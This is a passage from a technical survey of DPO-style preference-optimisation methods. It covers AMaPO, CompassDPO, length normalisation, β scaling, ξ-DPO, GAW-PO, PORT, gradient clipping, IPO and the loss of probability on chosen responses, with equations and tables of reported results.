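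The rule reverses if the batch mean is negative, which can happen early in training, before the model has learned to prefer the chosen responses. With μ = −0.5 and s = 1, a badly misranked pair at u = −2 gets no offset, while a correctly ranked pair at u = 1 gets an offset of 6.4. The correctly ranked pair then has the larger coefficient, 0.995 compared with 0.88. Multiplying by the absolute value of μ would avoid this.

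In tests by Deng and colleagues, all four models had length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than with SimPO. Their ablation is weaker evidence that each part of the offset helps.

| Version | Llama-3 8B Base | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.3 | 46.1 |
| Without standardising | 24.8 | 44.2 |
| Without the exponential | 24.0 | 47.1 |
| Without either | 20.7 | 47.2 |
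| Without the zero offset for pairs above the mean | 22.3 | 48.6 |

Every removal lowers the score on the base model, but three of the four raise it on the instruction-tuned model. Deng and colleagues point out that each removal lowered the instruction-tuned model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 7.2 to 7.0 or less. The ablation supports the full design for the base model, but the design's value for the instruction-tuned model is unclear.

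### CompassDPO: measuring gradient concentration

AMaPO raises the coefficients of below-average pairs, while *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of pairs with high losses. *CompassDPO* starts from the observation that plain DPO already concentrates its gradient on a small part of each batch.

They define a pair's gradient energy as its squared gradient norm and measure how concentrated this energy is in two ways. The first is the share of the batch's energy that comes from the 30% of pairs with the most energy. The second is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration and which here is the sum of the pairs' squared energy shares. Its inverse is the effective sample size with energies as weights, so an index of 0.25 means that the energy is as concentrated as in a batch of four pairs with equal energy.

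Both measures rose during DPO training of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and accuracy on held-out preferences stagnated or fell. The gradient stayed less concentrated with CompassDPO, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the DPO run lasted three epochs and the CompassDPO run only one.

A simple bound explains why concentration grows. Suppose a fraction η of the pairs have margins of −m or lower and the rest have margins of m or higher, with m positive. If the average squared length of the margin gradient is the same in both groups, the ratio of the misranked pairs' energy to that of the others is at least

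[η/(1 − η)] · e^(2m)

If 10% of pairs are misranked and m = 2.2, the ratio is about 9, so those pairs supply at least 90% of the gradient energy.

### CompassDPO's two controls

What Liu and colleagues call directional control mixes a pair's loss with the loss it would have if its labels were swapped:

(1 − w) · [−log σ(m)] + w · [−log σ(−m)]

With w held constant, mixing subtracts w from the usual pair coefficient, 1 − p, giving 1 − p − w. At w = 1, the loss equals the loss for the reversed label.

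The method assigns w according to how much the loss would fall if the labels were swapped, which simplifies to −m, so the most misranked pairs get the largest weights. The sparsemax function divides a total of 1 among the pairs and gives most of them exactly zero. The code multiplies these shares by 0.3 times the batch size and caps each result at 1, which keeps the average w in a batch at or below 0.3.

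In large batches this can amount to relabelling, although Liu and colleagues describe it as soft mixing. In a batch of 64, the multiplier is 19.2, so any pair with more than about 5% of the allocation reaches w = 1. The reversals may often be justified. In a run with Llama 3.2 3B, 1,469 training pairs (about 5% of the data) received a non-zero w, and a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 90% of them.

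The margins are a weak indicator of label quality early in training, so CompassDPO starts directional control only after 30% of the steps. Without this delay, it could perform worse than plain DPO.

Magnitude control then reduces the influence of the highest losses. It sets a threshold at the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch and pulls each loss above it towards the threshold:

(1 − v) · loss + v · threshold

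If v and the threshold are constants, this multiplies the pair's gradient by 1 − v. The value of v is the pair's share of the total excess above the threshold, multiplied by the batch size and by a strength between 0.02 and 0.5, then capped at 1. The strength rises when more of the batch has negative margins.

This cap acts on a pair's loss relative to the rest of the batch, so it reduces gradients even though DPO's coefficient never exceeds 1. It can also remove the most extreme pairs completely. With a strength of 0.26 and a batch of 64, any pair that accounts for more than 6% of the total excess has v = 1 and contributes no gradient. Moderately hard pairs keep part of their gradient.

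### CompassDPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained four models on about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety. A judge model compared each model's response with the dataset's chosen response and picked the safer one. The closest competitor was Dr.DPO, an earlier variant that also reduces sensitivity to high-loss pairs.

| Model | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
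| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8 | 88.9 | 90.2 |

CompassDPO beats DPO by 12 to 16 points and Dr.DPO by 1 to 3, so most of the gain over DPO does not depend on CompassDPO's particular controls. All the methods used the same learning rate and β = 0.1, so tuning each separately could change the small gap between CompassDPO and Dr.DPO.

In another experiment on Pythia, Liu and colleagues reversed a random 30% of the training labels. The table shows the win rate and the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe response, according to one of their two safety classifiers.

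| Method | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 30% reversed | Unsafe, original labels | Unsafe, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO remains the best method on both measures. It is clearly more robust on unsafe responses, which increase by 9 points, compared with 12 for DPO and 15 for Dr.DPO. However, its win rate falls the most, by 4.8 points, compared with 4.5 for Dr.DPO and 2.4 for DPO.

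Each control improved on DPO when used alone, and magnitude control helped more. This fits the earlier evidence that reducing the influence of the hardest pairs can improve training. Discarding every loss above the threshold made Llama 3.2 slightly safer than CompassDPO did, but it also lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge and conversation and made it refuse more harmless requests. The model evidently learned something useful from some of the high-loss pairs in this dataset.

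## Normalising the margin, the reward and the loss scale

Weights, caps and offsets do not determine how the margin is measured. Dividing log-probabilities by response length changes which pairs count as hard, and dividing the loss by β changes the size of every pair's gradient.

### Dividing by length

DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so long responses can reach extreme margins through tiny changes per token. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses averages instead and drops the reference policy. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, give its loss as

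L = −log σ(u − τ), with u = β · [log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|]

where |y| is the number of tokens and τ is a target for the margin. LN-DPO (2025), or length-normalised DPO, keeps the reference policy and averages the log-ratios:

L = −log σ(m), with m = β · {log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)]/|y⁺| − log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]/|y⁻|}

Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. For responses of 100 tokens, β = 10 with averages gives the same margin as β = 0.1 with sums.

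The table compares two pairs, one with 50 tokens in each response and one with 1,000. In both, training has gone slightly wrong, leaving the log-ratio per token 0.02 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one. For each pair, the table gives the resulting p, the hard-example factor (1 − p)² and the gradient norm with that factor detached. The norm is in units of the length of one token's gradient, assuming that token gradients are perpendicular and equally long.

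| Form of the margin | Tokens per response | Margin | p | Focal factor | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, β = 0.1 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Summed, β = 0.1 | 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 3.06 |
| Averaged, β = 10 | 50 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Averaged, β = 10 | 1,000 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

When the margin is summed over tokens, the long pair looks much harder and has 21 times the gradient norm of the short one. Length increases the gradient in two ways, by making the margin gradient larger and by lowering p, and the focal factor amplifies the effect of the lower p. If both pairs were correctly ranked by the same amount per token, the long one would instead look easy, and its focal factor would be a sixteenth of the short one's.

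Averaging gives the long and short pairs the same p and the same focal factor. It also reverses the difference in gradient norm, because the norm of a sum of perpendicular token gradients grows with the square root of length, while averaging divides by length. The long pair's norm is now less than a quarter of the short pair's. The norms would be equal if all the token gradients pointed the same way, so real pairs should fall somewhere between these two cases.

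Averaging also makes a single β work better for pairs of different lengths. Reaching p = 0.9 in the summed form at β = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.44 per token for the short pair and 0.022 for the long one. In the averaged form at β = 10, it requires 0.22 for both. LN-DPO is therefore plausibly more stable when developers vary β on data with mixed lengths, but it does not reduce sensitivity to the learning rate.

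### What averaging costs

A gap of 0.22 per token is a total log-ratio gap of 11 over 50 tokens and 220 over 1,000. DPO's loss becomes small at the same total gap for every pair, but with the averaged loss, the policy can move much further from the reference on long responses before the loss becomes small. The averaged log-ratio is also not the reward that DPO derives from the KL-regularised objective, so β no longer has its original meaning.

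Averaging log-probabilities over tokens gives a short, decisive error little weight in a long response. If a 1,000-token proof contains one wrong token whose log-probability should fall by 10, that correction lowers the response's average by only 0.01.

Shared openings cause a less obvious problem. In DPO, tokens that begin both responses cancel out of the gradient. With averages, each shared token has the coefficient

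β(1 − p) · (1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|)

which is zero only if the responses have equal length. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200. Each shared token then has a coefficient proportional to −1/400, so training pushes the shared opening down as hard as it pushes up each remaining token of the chosen response. When the chosen response is the shorter one, training pushes the opening up.

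### SimPO's target margin

SimPO has no reference policy to make every margin zero at the start of training. Its pair coefficient, σ(τ − u), therefore differs between pairs from the first step and is larger for pairs that the starting model ranks badly.

The coefficient stays high until u passes the target, so the choice of τ and β matters. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on pairs of responses that were close in quality and on pairs that were far apart. They measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

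| Data | β | τ = 6 | τ = 3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference in quality | 2 | 3.2 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| Large difference in quality | 10 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 30.2 |

They conclude that the effect of τ depends on the gaps in the dataset. But β also differs between the rows, and the target divided by β gives the required difference in average log-probability per token. At β = 2, a target of 6 requires a difference of 3, so a typical chosen token must be about 20 times as probable as a typical rejected one. At β = 10, the same target requires a difference of only 0.6. The collapse to 3.2 may therefore come from an unreachable target rather than from the data. Running both values of β on both datasets would distinguish between these explanations.

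Length normalisation does not remove the need for tuning. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with SimPO on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, where generation quality was best at the smallest learning rate, target and β they tried.

### Separating β's two roles

β determines how quickly the pair coefficient fades as the log-ratio gap grows, but it also multiplies the whole gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, removes the second role by dividing the loss by β:

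L = −(1/β) · log σ(βΔ)

For a fixed β above zero, this loss has its minimum at the same point as DPO's. The size of its slope and curvature with respect to Δ changes as follows.

| Property | Plain DPO | Loss divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative with respect to Δ | β · σ(−βΔ), below β | σ(−βΔ), below 1 |
| Derivative at the start of training | β/2 | 1/2 |
| Largest curvature | β²/4 | β/4 |
| Derivative as β approaches zero | 0 | 1/2 |

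These limits, like a cap on the weights, do not apply to the margin gradient. If a developer divides the loss by β = 0.1 but keeps the same learning rate, every step of plain gradient descent becomes ten times as large.

Kruzhilov also subtracts the constant (log 2)/β, which sets the loss to zero at Δ = 0 and does not affect the gradient. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, whose gradient is constant however large Δ becomes. Runs at β = 0 were less stable than any run with a positive β. This fits the degenerate text that Rafailov and colleagues saw when they removed the DPO coefficient that shrinks the gradient as Δ grows.

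### How far the policy moves at different values of β

Developers usually expect a smaller β to let the policy move further from the reference. Kruzhilov tested this by training adapters (small sets of added parameters) for Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset. All runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the same learning rate, and there were five seeds per β.

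The average gradient at the first step was proportional to β to within about 2%, as the formula predicts. The final KL divergence from the reference did not vary monotonically with β. The policy hardly moved at β = 0.0005, and the divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative falls below some small value ε. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to ε gives the final gap

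Δ = (1/β) · log(β/ε − 1)

If β is below 2ε, the derivative is too small at the start to move the policy. The gap is largest at β of about 4.6ε, then falls as the sigmoid term shrinks sooner. Kruzhilov estimates ε at about 0.0006 for these runs, which puts the peak near β = 0.0028. In the model, the gap is 59% of its peak at β = 0.01 and 11% at β = 0.1.

The estimate of ε comes from the same sweep that the model describes, so the position of the peak is not an independent test. The overall shape is better evidence for the model. ε also combines several effects, including gradient noise, learning-rate decay and run length, so the best β in one set-up is a poor guide to the best β in another.

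With the divided loss, the stopping condition becomes σ(−βΔ) = ε, and the final gap is proportional to 1/β. A smaller β then always allows a larger gap, as developers expect.

### Loss curves that hide different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the log-ratio gap Δ only through their product, so when β is small, the loss barely changes even as the policy does. At β = 0.001, increasing Δ from 0 to 100 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.644. If we subtract log 2 from the loss and divide by β, the same increase in Δ lowers the result from 0 to about −49.

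Runs that produce different policies can also have nearly the same loss. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared β = 0.01 with β = 0.02, halving the learning rate for the second run. The validation losses almost coincided, so they would not have helped in choosing β, but KL divergence from the reference differed by a factor of about three and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

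Two runs with the same product of β and learning rate will not necessarily have matching loss curves. If the margin gradient stayed constant, the margin βΔ would grow in proportion to β² times the learning rate, so the second run should have been faster. The match must depend on how the margin gradient changed during training, and Kruzhilov presents the match as an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

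Dividing the loss by β and multiplying the learning rate by β leaves the SGD steps unchanged. In experiments, the two versions followed nearly identical validation curves, and their benchmark scores did not differ significantly across eight paired runs on HelpSteer3. Kruzhilov claims no improvement over DPO with a well-tuned learning rate. Dividing the loss by β lets a developer change β without also changing the step size.

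### What the division changes under Adam

Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of SGD. If h is the DPO gradient with the factor β taken out, Adam's update is

−(learning rate) · avg(h) / [√avg(h²) + ε_A/β]

where avg is a running average and ε_A is a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. β appears only next to ε_A, and dividing the loss by β removes it from there. The division therefore matters under Adam only when ε_A/β is comparable to the typical gradient.

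Kruzhilov estimates from training logs that, at the start of training, Adam's steps fell to half their full size at β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Both thresholds then dropped as the gradients grew. Even with the higher threshold, Adam's steps at β = 0.01 are only about 0.1% below full size, so dividing the loss barely changes them at ordinary values of β.

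The division can still affect a run in other ways:

- **Other loss terms.** At β = 0.1, dividing the preference loss makes it ten times as strong relative to an added likelihood term, unless the developer rescales that term too.
- **Gradient clipping.** The raw norm is ten times as large, so a fixed clipping threshold takes effect sooner.
- **A β that varies.** Adam cannot cancel a factor that changes from one batch to the next. In the earlier β-DPO example, lowering β cut a hard batch's gradient coefficient by about 80%. With each batch's loss divided by its own β, the cut is only about 15%.

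Dividing the loss by a constant β does not change p, so it does not change which pairs a focal factor favours. It also does not change the ratio of a gradient spike to the usual gradient norm.

### ξ-DPO's bounded ratio

SimPO's difference in average log-probability has no upper limit, and β changes its scale. Fan and colleagues replace it with a ratio. Writing a⁺ and a⁻ for the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the ratio and the loss are

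R = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

L = [LeakyReLU(ξ − R)]²

Both averages are negative, so R lies between −1 and 1. Any β would cancel because it would multiply the numerator and denominator equally. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so pairs that have passed the target ξ are pulled back only weakly.

ξ is the only constant to choose, and it comes from the values of R before training. For pairs of similar quality, Fan and colleagues suggest the 90th to 95th percentile, and for pairs with clearer differences the 97th to 99.9th. At the 95th percentile, 95% of pairs start below the target and train at full strength.

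When R is below the target ξ, the derivative with respect to R has size 2(ξ − R), so a pair gets more weight as its ranking gets worse. With ξ = 0.2, a pair at R = −0.3 has five times the weight of one at R = 0.1. The weight cannot exceed 2(1 + ξ), but badly misranked pairs, including any with wrong labels, still get more weight than others.

Detaching the denominator makes the gradients with respect to a⁺ and a⁻ equal in size and opposite in sign. If it is not detached, the model can also increase the ratio on a correctly ranked pair by making both responses more probable. For example, R is 0.17 when the averages a⁺ and a⁻ are −1.0 and −1.4, and 0.29 when they are −0.5 and −0.9, although the difference between them is 0.4 in both cases.

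Bounding the ratio R does not bound its gradient. With a detached denominator, the gradient of R is the gradient of the difference multiplied by 1/|a⁺ + a⁻|. This multiplier is 0.42 for averages of −1.0 and −1.4, but 8.3 for −0.05 and −0.07, which a model might reach on predictable text such as boilerplate code. Highly probable tokens have smaller gradients, which offsets much of the increase. A floor on the denominator would limit the rest.

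Fan and colleagues report that ξ-DPO substantially outperforms existing methods and performs well across a reasonable range of ξ. Their training curves show the chosen response becoming more probable under ξ-DPO, whereas both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable under AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adaptive target.

### Prompt scales and total probability

Some prompts produce noisier labels than others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) therefore replaces DPO's margin with (βA − τk)/q(x), where A is the length-normalised log-ratio gap, k is how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, τ scales that strength, and q(x) is a learned scale for the prompt, between 0.5 and 2. A larger q flattens the loss, so errors on that prompt have less influence. To fit q, Khorasani and colleagues train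 five auxiliary models, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and freeze the scale before training the final policy. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way on HelpSteer3 won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts, according to a reward model. The figure was 55.8% with the learned scale alone, 56.6% with length normalisation alone, and 54.8% with neither. Each change alone added one or two points, within the margin of error, while the two together added more than ten. The size of the combined gain needs confirmation, because they used one training seed and did not retune every baseline. The fitted scale also absorbs other errors of the auxiliary models, so it does not necessarily measure annotator disagreement.

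To counter DPO's tendency to make both responses less probable, Im and colleagues add the penalty λ · {log[(P⁺ + P⁻)/(P⁺_ref + P⁻_ref)]}² to length-normalised DPO, where P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities under the policy or the reference. The penalty is zero when P⁺ + P⁻ equals its reference value, so the model can still move probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.7 with DPO to 25.0, a relative gain of 15%, although Im and colleagues state 20%. Average accuracy on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.0 points from its level before preference training, whereas DPO lowered it by 3.3. The method also improved on DPO on both measures for Mistral and OLMo, but adding the penalty to SimPO gave mixed results. Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account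 for much of the fall in probability. In a typical response after DPO, the worst token's log-probability fell by about 10, while most tokens changed by less than 2.5.

### GAW-PO: weighting the rejected tokens

A uniform average summarises a response poorly if a few tokens matter much more than the rest. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO's sums but gives each rejected token its own weight. A rejected answer often contains correct calculations or useful formatting, and DPO makes these less probable along with the mistake.

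The weights come from the gradients of the model before preference training:

1. For each token in the rejected response, the code computes the gradient of its log-probability. It does this in a low-rank adapter, because using all the parameters would cost too much.
2. It takes the dot product of this gradient with the gradient for the paired chosen response, and with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score s.
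3. It sets the token's weight to σ(−s/s_max), where s_max is the largest absolute score in that response.

A high score means that suppressing the token would also suppress the chosen response, so the token gets a low weight. The weights stay fixed during training. Computing them took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

The weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, because s/s_max lies between −1 and 1, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1. The most harmful token therefore gets less than three times the weight of the most useful one. Since the average weight is 0.489, GAW-PO also roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it.

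Halving the penalty on rejected tokens has a large effect by itself. In the earlier worked example, where both responses became less probable, a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token shrinks the log-ratio gap from 14.45 to 0.98. Training therefore barely rewards the model for lowering both probabilities. Opening tokens that both responses share also no longer cancel out, and the net effect is to push their probability up.

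### GAW-PO's sweep of β

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 pairs and averaged accuracy over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. At β = 0.1, GAW-PO scored 42.0 and DPO 41.0. GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's, which could account for the one-point gap.

They then used the higher rate for both methods and varied β from 0.2 to 0.002. The two performed similarly at large β. DPO was best at about 0.02 and dropped sharply below that, losing almost all its accuracy at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.8 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any β in the sweep.

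The optimiser explains why DPO collapsed here, whereas Kruzhilov found that the policy hardly moves when β is very small. Dutulescu and colleagues used AdamW, which restores the step size that a small β would otherwise reduce. But a small β still makes the coefficient fade more slowly. At β = 0.002, a pair needs a log-ratio gap of about 1,100 to reach p = 0.9, so almost every pair keeps contributing to the gradient at nearly full strength, much as in the less stable runs at β = 0.

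Two control runs at β = 0.002 separate the size of the penalty from its distribution.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Uniform weights prevent the collapse, so most of the stability comes from the smaller penalty. Choosing weights by gradient adds 2.1 points, more than half of which comes from HumanEval+. The score on that benchmark also changed sharply with a small change in the method. It fell to 63.0 when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset's average gradient with two cluster averages, but was 75.6 with four. The gradient-based weights appear to help with code, but their advantage elsewhere is smaller.

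A developer could try the uniform version first, since it needs no gradient computation. It scored higher at β = 0.002 than any method in the main comparison, which used β = 0.1 for DPO and GAW-PO.

### PORT: less weight on noisy tokens

GAW-PO assumes that the labels are correct and searches rejected responses for useful tokens, whereas PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, allows for wrong labels. PORT pairs the tokens at each position t of the two responses and weights each position in DPO's sum. The weights should bring the gradient on noisy data closer to the gradient on clean data.

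They derive an upper bound on the difference between these gradients. One part of the bound grows with the weight on noisy positions, and the other grows as the weighted data drift from the original distribution. Minimising a combination of the two gives

w ∝ exp(−λ · η · ‖∇δ‖)

where η is the probability that the pair's label is wrong, δ is the position's contribution to the log-ratio gap, and λ sets the strength of the weighting. At λ = 1, a position with η = 0.1 and a gradient norm of 1 has a relative weight of 0.90. With η = 0.4 and a norm of 3, the weight falls to 0.30. A large gradient matters only if the label is also doubtful, since η = 0 gives full weight whatever the norm.

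Developers don't know η, and they need extra backward passes to compute the gradient norms. Zhu and colleagues therefore rank all the tokens in a batch by log-probability and, at each position, subtract the chosen token's percentile from the rejected token's. The weight is an exponential function of this difference. A large positive difference means the rejected token is much more probable than the chosen one, which they treat as a sign of a wrong label.

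The theory assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but this proxy uses a percentile difference, which changes sign when they are swapped. An improbable rejected token can produce as large a gradient as an improbable chosen one, yet their differences have opposite signs. The practical weight therefore measures disagreement with the label more than gradient size, and like other asymmetric weights it can shift the optimum. Pairing tokens by position adds further noise, because tokens at the same position may be unrelated after the responses diverge.

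Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains over methods that weight whole pairs, on two dialogue and instruction datasets with several kinds of label noise. The positions that PORT flags as suspicious are also those where the model most clearly prefers the rejected token. A hard-example factor would instead give the same disagreement more weight in training.

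## Limiting the update and constraining the policy

Even with bounded weights and a normalised margin, a batch can produce a gradient far larger than usual. Developers can shrink the update or change the objective to discourage large policy changes. Several objectives proposed to make DPO more stable address a different failure, in which the chosen response loses probability even though the gradient norm may be normal.

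### Clipping keeps the direction

If the norm of the batch gradient exceeds a threshold, gradient clipping multiplies the whole gradient by the threshold divided by the norm. With a norm of 20 and a threshold of 1, this divides every pair's contribution by 20.

Clipping the average gradient preserves its direction, so a pair that dominated the gradient before clipping still dominates it afterwards. Suppose one pair in a batch of 64 contributes a vector of length 19.98 to the average gradient, and the other 63 pairs together contribute a perpendicular vector of length 0.90. The last column shows the alternative of clipping each pair's gradient to a norm of 8 before averaging.

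| Part of the gradient | No clipping | Batch clipped to 1 | Each pair clipped to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant pair | 19.98 | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| Other 63 pairs together | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Whole batch | 20 | 1 | 0.91 |

Clipping cuts the influence of the other 63 pairs by 95%, although they would have stayed below the threshold without the dominant pair. The step is still almost entirely in the direction of the dominant pair's gradient. If that pair is mislabelled, clipping makes the error smaller but does not correct it.

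Clipping each pair's gradient separately prevents a large gradient from dominating the update, because the other pairs' gradients have a norm of only about 7.3 and clipping leaves them unchanged. This requires computing a separate gradient for every pair. Code that already processes one pair at a time can do this with little extra computation, but it needs memory for a second copy of the gradient.

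A clipping threshold only makes sense relative to the usual gradient norm. Suppose the threshold is 1. If the norm is normally 0.05, a twentyfold spike only reaches 1 and isn't clipped. If the norm is normally 15, clipping reduces every batch's gradient to a norm of 1, so the threshold no longer separates spikes from ordinary steps.

### How a spike stays in Adam's averages

With its usual settings, Adam updates its two running averages for each parameter as

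a ← 0.9a + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

where g is the parameter's current gradient. The update is the learning rate times a/√v, apart from a small constant and a correction for the first steps. A spike leaves a within a few dozen steps but stays in v for much longer.

The table extends the earlier example, in which the gradient is constant except on one step, where it is 100 times as large. The last column assumes clipping reduced the spike to twice the normal gradient. Sizes are relative to a normal update.

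| Steps after the spike | Update without clipping | Update with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The spike batch has too much influence on the parameter and reduces the influence of later batches. Over the spike step and the next 50, the parameter moves about as far as it would in 46 normal updates, but the spike batch accounts for about 30 of those. One epoch on UltraFeedback with batches of 128 lasts fewer than 500 steps, so a spike halfway through can shrink the updates for the rest of the run.

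Clipping prevents most of this because it acts before the gradient enters the averages. It still allows one step of roughly normal size in the dominant pair's direction.

### Warm-up and a lower learning rate

During warm-up, the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical schedule for DPO, in which the rate warms up over the first 10% of steps and then declines along a cosine curve. With about 60,000 pairs and batches of 128, warm-up lasts about 47 steps.

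Warm-up limits how far an early spike moves the parameters, but it does not keep the spike out of Adam's averages. A spike distorts these averages more at first, when they contain few gradients. If the spike in the example occurs on step 10, updates on step 60, after warm-up has ended, are only 8% of their normal size. Clipping is therefore useful during warm-up too. In plain DPO, every pair starts with the same coefficient, so a spike on the very first steps must come from the margin gradients or their alignment rather than from hard pairs.

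A lower learning rate shrinks ordinary updates and spikes by the same factor. It can still make training more stable, because the gradient gives an accurate approximation of the loss only near the current parameters. For a small step of plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate halves the intended improvement but divides the error from curvature by four. Taking twice as many steps then gives the same intended improvement with half the total error. If the number of steps is fixed, the policy learns less.

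### IPO sets a target for the gap

DPO always rewards a larger log-ratio gap. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead sets a finite target. Yan and colleagues give its loss, which in the notation used here is

L = [Δ − 1/(2β)]²

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. In DPO's terms, the target corresponds to a margin of 0.5 and p = 0.62 for any value of β.

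The target also limits how far the policy moves when labels are noisy. If a fraction q of annotators prefer one response, the squared loss has its minimum at

Δ = (2q − 1)/(2β)

With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the optimal gap is 3 for IPO and 13.9 for DPO. With complete agreement and the same β, the optimal gap for IPO is 5, while DPO has no finite optimum.

The gradient is unbounded even though the target is finite. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is 2[Δ − 1/(2β)], so its size is 1/β at the start of training and grows without limit as a pair becomes more misranked. The table compares the two losses at β = 0.1.

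| Log-ratio gap Δ | DPO: size of derivative | Relative to start | IPO: size of derivative | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.099 | 2.0 | 110 | 11 |
| −20 | 0.088 | 1.8 | 50 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 40, reducing the gap | 4 |

IPO's derivative starts 200 times as large as DPO's. Adam cancels most of this constant difference, but a fixed clipping threshold does not. Adam cannot cancel each derivative's relative growth, which for a pair at −50 is elevenfold under IPO and at most twofold under DPO. IPO therefore puts more emphasis on badly misranked pairs than DPO. It also strongly pulls back pairs that have overshot the target.

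In practice, the target makes extreme gaps less likely. If a mislabelled pair resembles correctly labelled pairs that have settled at 5, its gap is probably near −5, where the derivative is only twice its starting size. Long responses are riskier, since a difference of 0.02 per token over 1,000 tokens makes a gap of 20. A developer could bound the derivative by replacing the square with a Huber loss, which becomes linear beyond a chosen distance from the target.

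In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by an average of 0.95 under IPO, compared with 11.90 under DPO. This smaller drift in probabilities is not evidence of smaller gradient spikes. Yan and colleagues report that IPO performed better than DPO on mathematical reasoning but worse on poem generation.

### Why chosen responses lose probability

The DPO loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, a property that Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call likelihood underdetermination. For a single pair, their decomposition of the loss becomes

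−log σ(m) = −m/2 + KL + log 2

where KL is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m). The term −m/2 rewards a larger margin, and the KL term penalises moving away from even odds. Both depend only on the margin, so neither opposes a joint fall.

Guo and colleagues argue that the penalty should cover every possible response, not just the labelled pair. To make this computationally practical, they treat all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. At an optimum, if one exists, the ratio of policy probability to reference probability is the same for all unlabelled responses, higher for chosen responses and lower for rejected ones. With only one pair, the chosen response must end above its reference probability, because the average ratio, weighted by reference probability,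 is 1. The proof assumes a policy that can set every response's probability independently, which a real network cannot do.

Shared parameters explain how the fall happens during training. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one small DPO step. If a and b are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

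‖a‖² − a·b for the chosen response, and a·b − ‖b‖² for the rejected one

When the two gradients point in similar directions, a·b is large, and lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. In the table, the chosen response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected response's has length 1.5. The last column gives the length of a − b, which determines the gradient norm when β and the pair coefficient are fixed.

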